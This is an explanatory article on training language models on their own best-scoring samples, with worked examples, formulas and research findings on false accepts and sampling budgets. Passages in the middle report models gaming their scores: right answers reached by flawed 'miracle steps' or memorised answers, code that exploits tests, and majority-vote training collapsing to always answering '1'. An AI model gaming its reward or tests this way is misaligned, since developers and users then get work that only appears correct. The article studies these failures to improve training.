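# Training a model on its own highest-utility samples, without a learned reward model

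## What training on a model's own best samples means

A generative model, such as a language model, gives different outputs when it answers the same prompt several times, and some are better than others. Training on a model's own best samples means generating many outputs, scoring them, and training the model to produce more like the ones that score highest. Researchers use the method mostly where outputs are easy to score, as with mathematics problems that have an answer key or programs that have tests. In its simplest form, it doesn't need a learned reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict the scores of outputs that nobody has judged.

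### One problem, eight solutions

A word problem might read, "A train ticket costs £12, and children pay half. How much does a family of two adults and three children pay?" The answer in the key is 42.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a word problem in which children travel at half fare and the correct total is 42. Three solutions reach 42. Three reach 60 because they charge the children full fare, one reaches 30 because it halves everybody's fare, and one sets the problem up properly but adds 24 and 18 to get 43. A short program compares each final number with the correct answer, scores matches 1 and the rest 0, and discards the solutions that scored 0. A training step then changes the model's weights so that, given this problem, it becomes slightly more likely to write the three correct solutions word for word. The step uses no information about what went wrong in the other five,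 so the addition error in one is treated the same as the misapplied discount in another. Over thousands of problems, the hope is that whatever the successful solutions share, such as halving only the children's fares, also becomes more likely on problems outside the training set.

The whole procedure is already there:

1. Choose a utility, the score that training is meant to raise. In the ticket problem it is agreement with the key.
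2. Draw samples from the model, eight in this case.
3. Select. A selection rule turns scored samples into training data, and the rule in this case keeps every sample with a score of 1.
4. Train the model on the selected samples.
5. Repeat, with the updated model writing the next batch. One pass through sampling, scoring, selecting and training is a round, and the model before the first round is the base model.

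### What the method leaves out

Where no program can do the scoring, developers have usually built a scorer out of human opinions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give a clear early example. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. Then they fitted a network r, which assigns a number to any output y for a prompt x, so that the chosen continuation y_b would get as large a share as possible of

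exp r(x, y_b) / [exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) + exp r(x, y₃)].

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model r scored highly, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This stage used two million sampled outputs. People made 5,000 comparisons for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarising, so the reward model scored a great many texts that no person had read.

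Selecting samples directly by utility removes the learned reward model and the stage that trains it, but the samples still need scores. These can come from a program, an existing metric, or people who rate the samples themselves. Human ratings of every sample can be used in training without a reward model. A reward model is involved only if a network learns from the ratings and then scores new samples, because the network is extrapolating from judged outputs to unjudged ones.

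Ziegler and colleagues also compared the two arrangements in an artificial test where a sentiment classifier stood in for the human judge. Some runs trained directly on the classifier's score. Others trained on a reward model fitted to data showing only which continuation the classifier rated best. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the fitted model worked nearly as well as the score itself, and it sometimes sped up early training. A reward model can therefore be a good substitute for the score, but fitting it takes many queries, and in this test the score was already available.

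The source of the scores is a separate choice from how they are used to change the model. Ziegler and colleagues combined a reward model with reinforcement learning, but one can also run reinforcement learning with scores from an answer checker, or use a reward model only to pick samples for imitation.

The boundary is less clear when a learned model scores the samples. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), ran the sample-select-train loop with a reward model that they had fitted to a public set of human preferences. It agreed with the human choice in about 75% of validation comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training, lists Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, among the systems whose makers selected samples in this way. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) is harder to classify.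 It scored translations with Metric X, a learned network that the paper calls a reward model. Metric X technically is one, but it already existed as a metric for evaluating translations, so nobody had to fit it for the training run.

Findings from work that uses a learned reward model still apply to selection itself, such as how many samples to draw or how a higher threshold changes the amount of training data, because the fine-tuning step uses only the selected samples, not the reasons they were selected. The cases differ in how far the score can be trusted, since a preference network and an answer key make different mistakes. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the original RAFT researchers, later showed how little of the method depends on what scores the samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, they kept the RAFT loop but replaced the reward model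 with a program that checks mathematical answers.

### The quantities involved

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, y₂, …) for a prompt x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real solutions are hundreds of tokens long, which makes the product tiny, so calculations use its natural logarithm, which is −1.02 for this answer.

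Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with outputs and adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(y | x) over the pairs. If a step raises the probability of the answer above from 0.36 to 0.40, its loss, the negative log probability, falls from 1.02 to 0.92. People usually write the outputs, but in the loop the model writes them and the selection rule chooses which to keep. This is positive-only training because the rejected samples aren't used.

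A policy gradient is an update from reinforcement learning, where "policy" means the model considered as a rule for choosing outputs. It multiplies each sample's push by the sample's score, following the average of

r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x),

where r is now any score, learned or not, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability fastest. Suppose the right ticket solutions score 1 and the wrong ones 0. The five failures then vanish from the sum, and the first step points the same way as fine-tuning on the three successes. If the wrong ones score −1 instead, the update also pushes those five down.

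GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a policy-gradient method that DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model made popular. It compares scores within the group of samples drawn for the same prompt. Sample i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If three of eight solutions are right, the mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right solution gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. A group whose solutions are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the update, because all its scores are the same.

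KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained model and its base model, it is the average of log(trained probability / base probability) over the outputs that the trained model produces. If the base model splits evenly between two answers and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The order of the two models matters. Dong and colleagues explain that, in this order, the divergence stays small only if the trained model puts little probability on outputs that were very unlikely under the base model.

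Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the average of −log p over the model's own outputs. In the two-answer example it falls from 0.69 nats to 0.33, and it would reach zero if the model gave the same answer every time.

The last of these measures, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k samples for a problem is correct. A model that solves the ticket problem three times in eight has a pass@1 of 37.5% and, if the samples are independent, a pass@8 of 1 − (5/8)⁸, about 98%.

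### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learning rule that Hinton had described in 1989. They found conditions under which the rule must increase the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Ordinary gradient ascent has no such guarantee for large steps. Their proof maps the rule onto a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical procedure from 1977 that alternates between estimating unobserved quantities and refitting the model to those estimates.

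The cross-entropy method uses the same loop with a much simpler generator. It draws random candidate solutions, refits the sampling distribution to the best-scoring "elite" ones, and draws again (*The Cross-Entropy Method for Mathematical Programming*, slides). *Clever Algorithms*, a handbook of optimisation techniques, covers the method and cites Reuven Rubinstein's papers of 1997 and 2001. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), which Rubinstein co-wrote, gives a fuller account. In robotics, *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework into a regression that weights examples by their reward. Peters and Schaal valued it for learning "without dangerous jumps in solution space", which matters on a physical arm.

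Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, added neural networks to the method and named it expert iteration. For the game of Hex on a 9 × 9 board, a slow tree search that simulated 10,000 games per move acted as the expert, and a network learned to imitate its moves. A trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, which made it a better expert for the network to copy next. With language models, drawing many samples and checking them replaces the tree search. The samples kept after checking are better than a typical single attempt, and training on them brings the model's single attempts closer to that quality.

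Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (self-taught reasoner), applied the loop to written reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to explain its reasoning before answering, kept the explanations that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger. They also pointed out that discarding wrong answers approximates a policy gradient with scores of 0 and 1. A problem the model never solves yields no training data, so progress stops when the model stops solving new problems. To get around this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for an explanation, and trained on that explanation as if the model had written it without the hint. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried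 this remedy in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

RAFT and ReST followed in April and August 2023.

### One loop under many names

Singh and colleagues returned to the EM account and used it to show how closely these methods are related. Let O = 1 stand for the event that an output is good, and let its probability be proportional to f(r(x, y)), where f is non-negative and never falls as the score rises. The aim is to make good outputs likely. For any distribution q over outputs,

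log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q, and p inside the KL term is the model. One half of the algorithm holds the model fixed and finds the q that makes the right-hand side largest. This turns out to be the model's own distribution with each output reweighted by f(r(x, y)), which sampling and selecting approximate. The other half holds q fixed and fits the model to it, which is supervised fine-tuning on weighted samples. Neither half can lower the right-hand side. The guarantee belongs to the exact version, though, and eight samples per problem and a network trained for a limited time only come near it.

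Different choices of f give different methods. ReST sets f to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Reward-weighted regression sets f to the exponential of the score. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues tested on mathematics and programming, uses scores of 0 and 1 and sets f to the score itself. RAFT keeps only the top sample for each prompt. The methods also differ in what scores the samples and in which weights each round of training starts from.

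| Method | Source of the score | What the model trains on | Starting weights each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (2017) | Game results, by way of tree search | Move choices of the search | A fresh network |
| STaR (2022) | Answer key | One solution per problem if correct, plus hinted ones | Base model |
| RAFT (2023) | Reward model | Best of K samples per prompt | Current model |
| ReST (2023) | Metric X | Samples above a rising threshold, mixed with the original data | Current model |
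| ReST-EM (2023) | Automatic correctness check | Correct samples | Base model |
| RAFT as Xiong and colleagues ran it (2025) | Answer-checking program | Correct samples among four per prompt | Current model |

The names of these methods are a poor guide to their settings. "Rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from an easy distribution and keeping the draws that pass a test. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter on training language models, includes a trained reward model in the definition, while Xiong and colleagues use the term for a loop with an answer checker and treat it as another name for RAFT. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the ReST name even more loosely. Its training stage uses filtering to pick partial solutions as starting points, has the model write new endings from there, and improves those endings by reinforcement learning instead of imitating the ones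 it had already sampled.

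## Choosing the utility and measuring its errors

The loop trains a model on whatever outputs the utility scores highly, so scoring mistakes affect the training data. A false accept is an output that passes the check though it isn't what the developer wanted, and a false reject is a good output that fails. Every kind of check makes both mistakes, but their proportions and consequences vary from one kind to another.

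### What each kind of score measures

Comparing a final answer with a key is the fastest check, taking a small fraction of a second per sample. It can reject a right answer in an unexpected format, such as "forty-two pounds" where the key has 42. It also covers only the last line, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass.

Unit tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Testing each sample takes seconds or minutes of computing, and the code runs in an isolated environment because nobody has read it. Code that breaks only on untested inputs still passes, as does code written to exploit the tests. Correct code fails if the tests require a detail that the task never mentioned.

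A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, usually within seconds or minutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, note that formal proofs rule out correct answers with faulty steps, but that translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements is still hard. The remaining errors are therefore mostly in the statement. If a bad translation includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so the checker will accept a proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

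Human ratings cover qualities that no program can score, such as whether an explanation is clear. But paid raters spend minutes on each sample, and their ratings measure how good an output looks to a person with limited time and knowledge, so they can miss a mistake that is stated confidently.

Quality metrics, such as the Metric X network that scored translations in ReST, give each output a numerical score instead of marking it right or wrong. A learned metric takes one pass through a network to score each output. It typically errs by ranking outputs in the wrong order. For example, it might score a fluent translation that drops a clause above a clumsy but complete one.

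### The false-accept calculation

Suppose a check accepts every correct output and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 1,000 samples include 50 correct ones, which all pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which 19 pass. The selected set then has 69 samples, and 28% of them are wrong. If the model is right half the time, 500 correct samples and 10 wrong ones pass, so 2% of the selected set is wrong.

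In general, let p be the model's success rate, a the fraction of correct outputs that the check accepts, and f the fraction of wrong outputs that it accepts. Then

share of selected samples that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [a·p + f(1 − p)].

With a = 1 and f = 0.02:

| Model's success rate | Wrong among the selected samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

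A check's error rate therefore means little without the model's success rate, and hard prompts give the largest share of wrong samples among those accepted. False rejects increase that share. At a 5% success rate, it rises from 28% to 43% if the same check also rejects half the correct outputs.

The rule for choosing among accepted samples also affects the error rate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the model's success rate is 5% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half. Keeping every accepted sample gives a training set that is about 5% wrong, because most of the samples come from the easy prompts. Keeping one accepted sample per prompt, with enough draws that every prompt has one, raises that to about 15%, because half the samples now come from the hard prompts. A developer could drop the hardest prompts, but the model often has the most left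 to learn on those. Another option is to use a stricter check on those prompts only.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

The calculation treats f as a constant, but with an answer key, f depends on how easily bad reasoning can produce the right number. Competition problems often have an answer of the form m/n and ask for m + n. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a solution that reaches 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22. Both fractions give m + n = 29, so the wrong solution matches the key.

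Wang and colleagues had annotators read solutions with correct final answers step by step and mark those with flawed reasoning. Open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math families wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, AIME, a harder American competition, and Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. They report the share of correct-answer solutions that were flawed, the same quantity as in the table above. For their largest mathematical model, this share rose with problem difficulty, as the calculation would predict. General-purpose models had higher shares than mathematical ones on AIME, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher share than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Each solution in these comparisons had the highest reward-model score among 256 samples, so selecting by that score had not eliminated flawed reasoning.

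In one example, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer, 3, was still correct.

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on answer matching, with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then sorted the trained model's flawed solutions by type. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Numerical coincidences accounted for 22 cases. In 21 cases the model inferred a general rule from a few examples, and another 21 involved what the researchers call miracle steps, where a derivation goes nowhere and the correct result then appears without justification. The rest were unproven assumptions (18) and errors that happened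 not to affect the answer (15).

These flaws change how capable the model looks. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, it produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. Mang and colleagues report a gap of 31.2 percentage points between that measure and the usual one, which counts final answers only. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the reasoning. Its verdicts agreed well with the human annotators', with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

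Stronger models from 2025 made the same kind of error. On 32 questions, the researchers found flawed reasoning behind a right answer in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had picked questions on which every correct answer from their small model came from bad reasoning, so these figures don't estimate how often the error occurs on ordinary problems, but they do show that it doesn't disappear with scale.

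Some miracle steps may come from memorized answers. Mang and colleagues asked their model for final answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Perhaps the model had seen these problems in its original training data, remembered the answer, and jumped to it when the derivation failed. The researchers call this evidence correlational. If they are right, well-known problems make poor training prompts, because a remembered answer matches the answer key just as well as one the model worked out.

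Wang and colleagues argue that training on such samples teaches a model answers instead of methods, but they ran no training experiment. Mang and colleagues ran one in which they replaced answer matching with a learned scorer that grades the whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the 26.7% rose to 62.6%. Some of the gain may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the marking schemes and supplied the grades that the scorer learned from. The scorer is also a learned reward model, which answer matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

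Showing the model the answer, as STaR did for problems the model had failed, reliably produces more of these flawed samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this step, called rationalisation, as STaR's key insight, because a model can write a plausible chain of reasoning to an answer it couldn't have reached alone. But the answer check can no longer be used to separate valid reasoning from reasoning that is only plausible. With the answer in the prompt, nearly every solution ends on it, so a and f are both close to 1 and the share of flawed samples is close to 1 − p, where p is now the rate of valid reasoning. If that rate is still 5% with the hint, about 95% of the selected samples are flawed. The hint may well raise the rate by letting the model work backwards, but the rate also starts lowest on the problems the model failed. Singh and colleagues saw an increase in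 flawed solutions with rationalisation and left it out of ReST-EM, though they gave no figures for the increase.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Two audits by OpenAI measured the opposite error in software tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. Each task comes with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and the model doesn't see these tests. Three engineers had reviewed every candidate task to remove unfair ones, so the set had already been checked far more carefully than most training data.

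OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up at least 16% of its 500 tasks.

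OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found it no better. A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, and human engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some of the faults caused false accepts rather than false rejects. The fault the engineers marked most often, in 9.4% of all tasks, was tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The agent pipeline marked 4.1% of tasks for this fault.

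In training, wrongly rejecting a good sample wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false. The samples that pass are a larger risk. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, only solutions that guess or remember the name will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated parameter, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. Selecting samples with such a test would favour memorised fixes over correct ones.

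### Scoring by agreement

When a task has no key, tests or raters, a developer can still score samples against one another. Majority vote gives a score of 1 to every sample whose final answer is the commonest in its group, and 0 to the rest. Beyond drawing the samples, it costs almost nothing. If each sample is independently right with probability p, the chance that more than half of N samples are right is

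Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, this approaches 1 as N grows, provided p is above 0.5. With 11 samples and p = 0.6, it is 75%. With p = 0.4 it is 25%, and drawing more samples makes it smaller. The right answer can still win with under half the votes if the wrong answers scatter, but often they don't. In the ticket problem, 42 and 60 tied with three votes each, because charging children full fare is a mistake that several solutions shared. Voting therefore cleans up the prompts that a model mostly gets right, and it can make the hard ones worse.

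Translations and summaries hardly ever match word for word, so votes don't work for them. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection replaces exact agreement with a similarity score u and picks the output that is most similar, on average, to the other samples:

ŷ = the yᵢ with the largest value of (1/(n − 1)) · Σ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i.

If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the selected sample has the most common answer. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 64 samples need 2,016 comparisons, or twice that if u depends on the order of the pair. MBR favours typical outputs, so it doesn't filter out mistakes that most samples share or that u does not penalize. Translation researchers use MBR to choose outputs and to build training data.

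In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested a long training run with majority vote as the only score. At each step, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution that agreed with the most common answer to its problem scored 1. The researchers applied a policy-gradient update instead of fine-tuning on the selected samples. A comparison run scored solutions against the correct answers.

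On competition problems outside the training set, the model trained by vote on problems from MATH or past AIME papers roughly matched the best accuracy of the comparison run, which used the answer key. At its peak it was about twice as accurate as the base model. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the vote-trained model also improved quickly and reached about 75% of what training with the key eventually achieved. Between 400 and 600 steps, its accuracy peaked and began to collapse, just as the vote score and the KL divergence from the base model jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1.

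This happens because majority vote measures agreement, and a model that answers 1 to every problem agrees with itself perfectly. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems this is easier to learn than the mathematics. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 100%, whether or not that answer is correct. With an answer key, a solution that ends on the wrong number fails however often the model repeats it, but with voting, training can push f to 100%.

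In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by majority vote on science questions ended up answering 0 to every question. Its reasoning could still be sensible. In one solution, it correctly found that a mixture needed 68.4 g of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse within their training budget. The first was to stop early, and a labelled set of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to decide when. The second was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which worked even when they judged easiness by the size of the majority, without labels. The third was to take the votes once, from the base model, and keep those labels fixed. This last result is encouraging for sample-select-train loops, which also keep their labels fixed during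 a round. But a loop that takes a new vote every round is closer to the setup that collapsed, and the experiment doesn't show how many rounds would be safe.

The early gains also call for some caution, since all the models in the experiment came from the Qwen family. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points to studies in which gains from label-free training came from meaningless rewards or from test problems the model had already seen, and it describes when such training works as unsettled.

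### How many samples to read by hand

A developer can estimate the false accepts in a training set by reading a random draw of selected samples in full. If n samples contain no error, the highest error rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 100 clean samples that is 3%, because a set with more errors than that would produce a clean hundred less than 5% of the time. Finding an error or two raises the limit:

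| Samples read | Limit if none is wrong | Limit if one is wrong | Limit if two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Sixty clean samples are thus enough to rule out an error rate of 5%, and ruling out 1% takes 300. But a single draw from the whole set can miss errors on hard prompts. In the earlier mixture, hard prompts supply only 69 of every 579 selected samples, so a draw of 100 includes about 12 of them. Even if all 12 are clean, up to 22% of the selected samples from hard prompts could be wrong. It is better to group prompts by the model's success rate and read 60 samples from each group, starting with the hardest.

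The readers make mistakes too. Mang and colleagues' annotators set aside four problems that were too hard for them or whose solutions they couldn't confidently follow, and OpenAI's engineers and agents differed by 49 tasks on the same benchmark. Two people should read each sample independently and resolve any disagreements. A strong language model can first flag suspicious solutions, but the limits in the table no longer apply if people read only those.

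Finding false rejects requires a separate check of outputs that failed. The best place to start is prompts where every sample fails, since OpenAI found its flawed tests by examining tasks that a strong model kept failing. The whole audit is also worth repeating after each round, because the success rate will have changed, and with it the share of wrong samples.

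## Drawing the samples: how many are needed

Sampling usually takes most of the computing time, because the model writes every output one token at a time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of their own training runs, reports that sampling takes up the large majority of each training step. The number of samples a developer needs depends mostly on how often the model succeeds.

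### The price of one success

If a model solves a prompt with probability p and the draws are independent, one correct sample costs 1/p draws on average. The chance of at least one success in n draws is the prompt's pass@n:

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Average draws per success | At least one in 4 draws | At least one in 16 | At least one in 64 | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
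| 50% | 2 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 59% | 97% | over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 19% | 56% | 96% | 59 |
| 2% | 50 | 8% | 28% | 73% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 2% | 8% | 27% | 598 |

The average success rate over a set of prompts is a poor guide to how many samples are needed. A model with an average of 2% might solve every prompt 2% of the time, or it might always solve 2% of the prompts and never solve the rest. With 64 draws per prompt, the first model would produce at least one correct solution for about 73% of the prompts, and the second for only 2%. To tell the two apart, a developer can count the prompts with at least one success and see whether the count keeps growing with more draws.

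### Why easy prompts fill the training set

Suppose a model solves 500 prompts 80% of the time and another 500 only 2% of the time. With 16 draws per prompt, the easy prompts yield about 6,400 correct samples and the hard ones 160, or 2.4% of the training set. Increasing to 64 draws raises the share of hard prompts with at least one correct sample from 28% to 73%, but hard prompts still supply only 2.4% of the training set, with about 640 samples against 25,600. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao et al., 2025) identifies this bias toward easy prompts as a weakness of RAFT and similar methods, which give every prompt the same number of draws.

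The simplest remedy is to cap the number of samples kept per prompt. If the developer keeps at most one, the hard prompts make up 22% of the training set with 16 draws per prompt and 42% with 64. The cap reduces sampling only if the developer stops drawing once a prompt has enough successes. With a limit of 64 draws and a stop at the first success, an easy prompt takes 1.25 draws on average and a hard one about 36. The 1,000 prompts then need about 19,000 draws instead of 64,000, and the same number end up with a solution. Real savings are smaller, because hardware generates many samples at once. Yao and colleagues describe a related method by Tong and colleagues (2024), which keeps drawing from a fixed model until each prompt has m correct solutions. This takes m/p draws per prompt on average, so it needs an upper limit for prompts that the model never solves.

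Both remedies also raise the share of false accepts, because more of the training set then comes from hard prompts.

### Prompts that give no signal

In positive-only training, a prompt with no successes yields no training data. A prompt that the model always solves does, but on average the first update from it is zero too. To see why, let C be the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's correct solutions, and W the average over its wrong ones. Across all of the model's own samples this gradient averages to zero, because probabilities sum to one and raising some of them lowers others. Therefore

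p·C + (1 − p)·W = 0, which gives C = (1 − p)·(C − W).

Moving the model in the direction C − W makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. On average, a correct sample pushes the model in this direction with strength 1 − p, which is 0.98 for a prompt with a 2% success rate, 0.2 at 80% and zero at 100%. With only a few samples the average doesn't cancel exactly, so training on a mastered prompt still favours whichever solutions the model happened to draw. This doesn't improve accuracy and can reduce diversity.

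GRPO gets no signal from unanimous groups, whether all right or all wrong. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that its average push along the same direction has strength √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50% and zero at both ends. The chance that a group of G samples is unanimous, and so wasted, is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With eight samples this is 85% at a success rate of 2%, under 1% at 50%, and 66% at 95%.

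As training goes on, more prompts become easy while the model still fails the hardest ones, so fewer prompts give mixed results. Verma describes the resulting stall, in which the average score flattens and it is easy to conclude that the model has learned all it can. The training loss does not reliably reveal the stall, because a KL penalty can keep the loss moving after the rest of the update has dropped to zero. Verma recommends logging the share of groups whose scores are identical, split into all-right and all-wrong. If that share climbs towards one, the run is out of usable prompts, and the split shows whether the prompts have become too easy or were always too hard.

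In Verma's first serious run, the score stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task at all. In a later run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on difficult competition problems with eight attempts per prompt, and about 70% of its steps had a score and a loss of exactly zero. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the steps with mixed results had an average score of 0.48, and the model was learning. A long stretch of zeros can therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it needs many attempts to succeed. A trial before training can distinguish the two by checking whether any group of attempts at the same prompt has mixed results. Some prompts the model always fails may also have a faulty answer key or test, in which case drawing more samples won't help.

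### Choosing prompts before drawing

Dropping unanimous groups after sampling avoids a useless update, but the samples must still be generated. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network of 0.6 billion parameters to predict from a question's text how much the scores would vary. The main model then drew 16 samples for each of the questions with the highest predictions. They tested this on OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than 3 million problems, with five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. The comparison was fair on hardware because both methods used eight GPUs, including the one that their method used for the predictor.

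An older method that picks questions whose predicted success rate is near a target matched GRPO's accuracy with only one of the five models, so such filters don't always help. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradAlign* that filtering by success rate can also let through wrongly labelled or unhelpful problems. They instead keep problems whose gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient on a small, trusted validation set. They report about 65% extra computing, although their formula gives about 52% with the settings they list.

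### Giving more draws to some prompts

Instead of dropping prompts, a developer can spread a fixed budget unevenly. GVM-RAFT, the method of Yao and colleagues, aims to make the training gradient as steady as possible. It averages the accepted solutions for each prompt, so that a hard prompt with two solutions counts as much as an easy one with twelve. An average of two is much noisier, though. If prompt i gets nᵢ draws, it has about pᵢnᵢ accepted solutions, and the variance of its average is at most

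Gᵢ² / (pᵢnᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the typical size of the gradient from one accepted solution. For a fixed total number of draws, the sum over prompts is smallest when one more draw would reduce the variance equally everywhere. That happens when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ.

On its own, this rule would spend enormous numbers of draws on prompts that the model almost never solves. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

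nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √(pᵢ + α/pᵢ^(β−1)), with α = 0.001 and β = 2 in their experiments.

If all the Gᵢ are equal, the number of draws peaks at a success rate of about 3% and falls to zero for prompts the model never solves. In the earlier example with an average of 16 draws, an easy prompt gets about 7 and a hard one about 25. Hard prompts then supply 8% of the correct samples instead of 2.4%, and 39% of hard prompts have at least one solution instead of 28%.

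The method runs in four steps:

1. Draw a few pilot samples for every prompt.
2. Estimate each prompt's success rate and gradient size from them.
3. Divide the main budget by the formula and draw the samples.
4. Train on the accepted ones for about ten updates, then estimate again with the new model.

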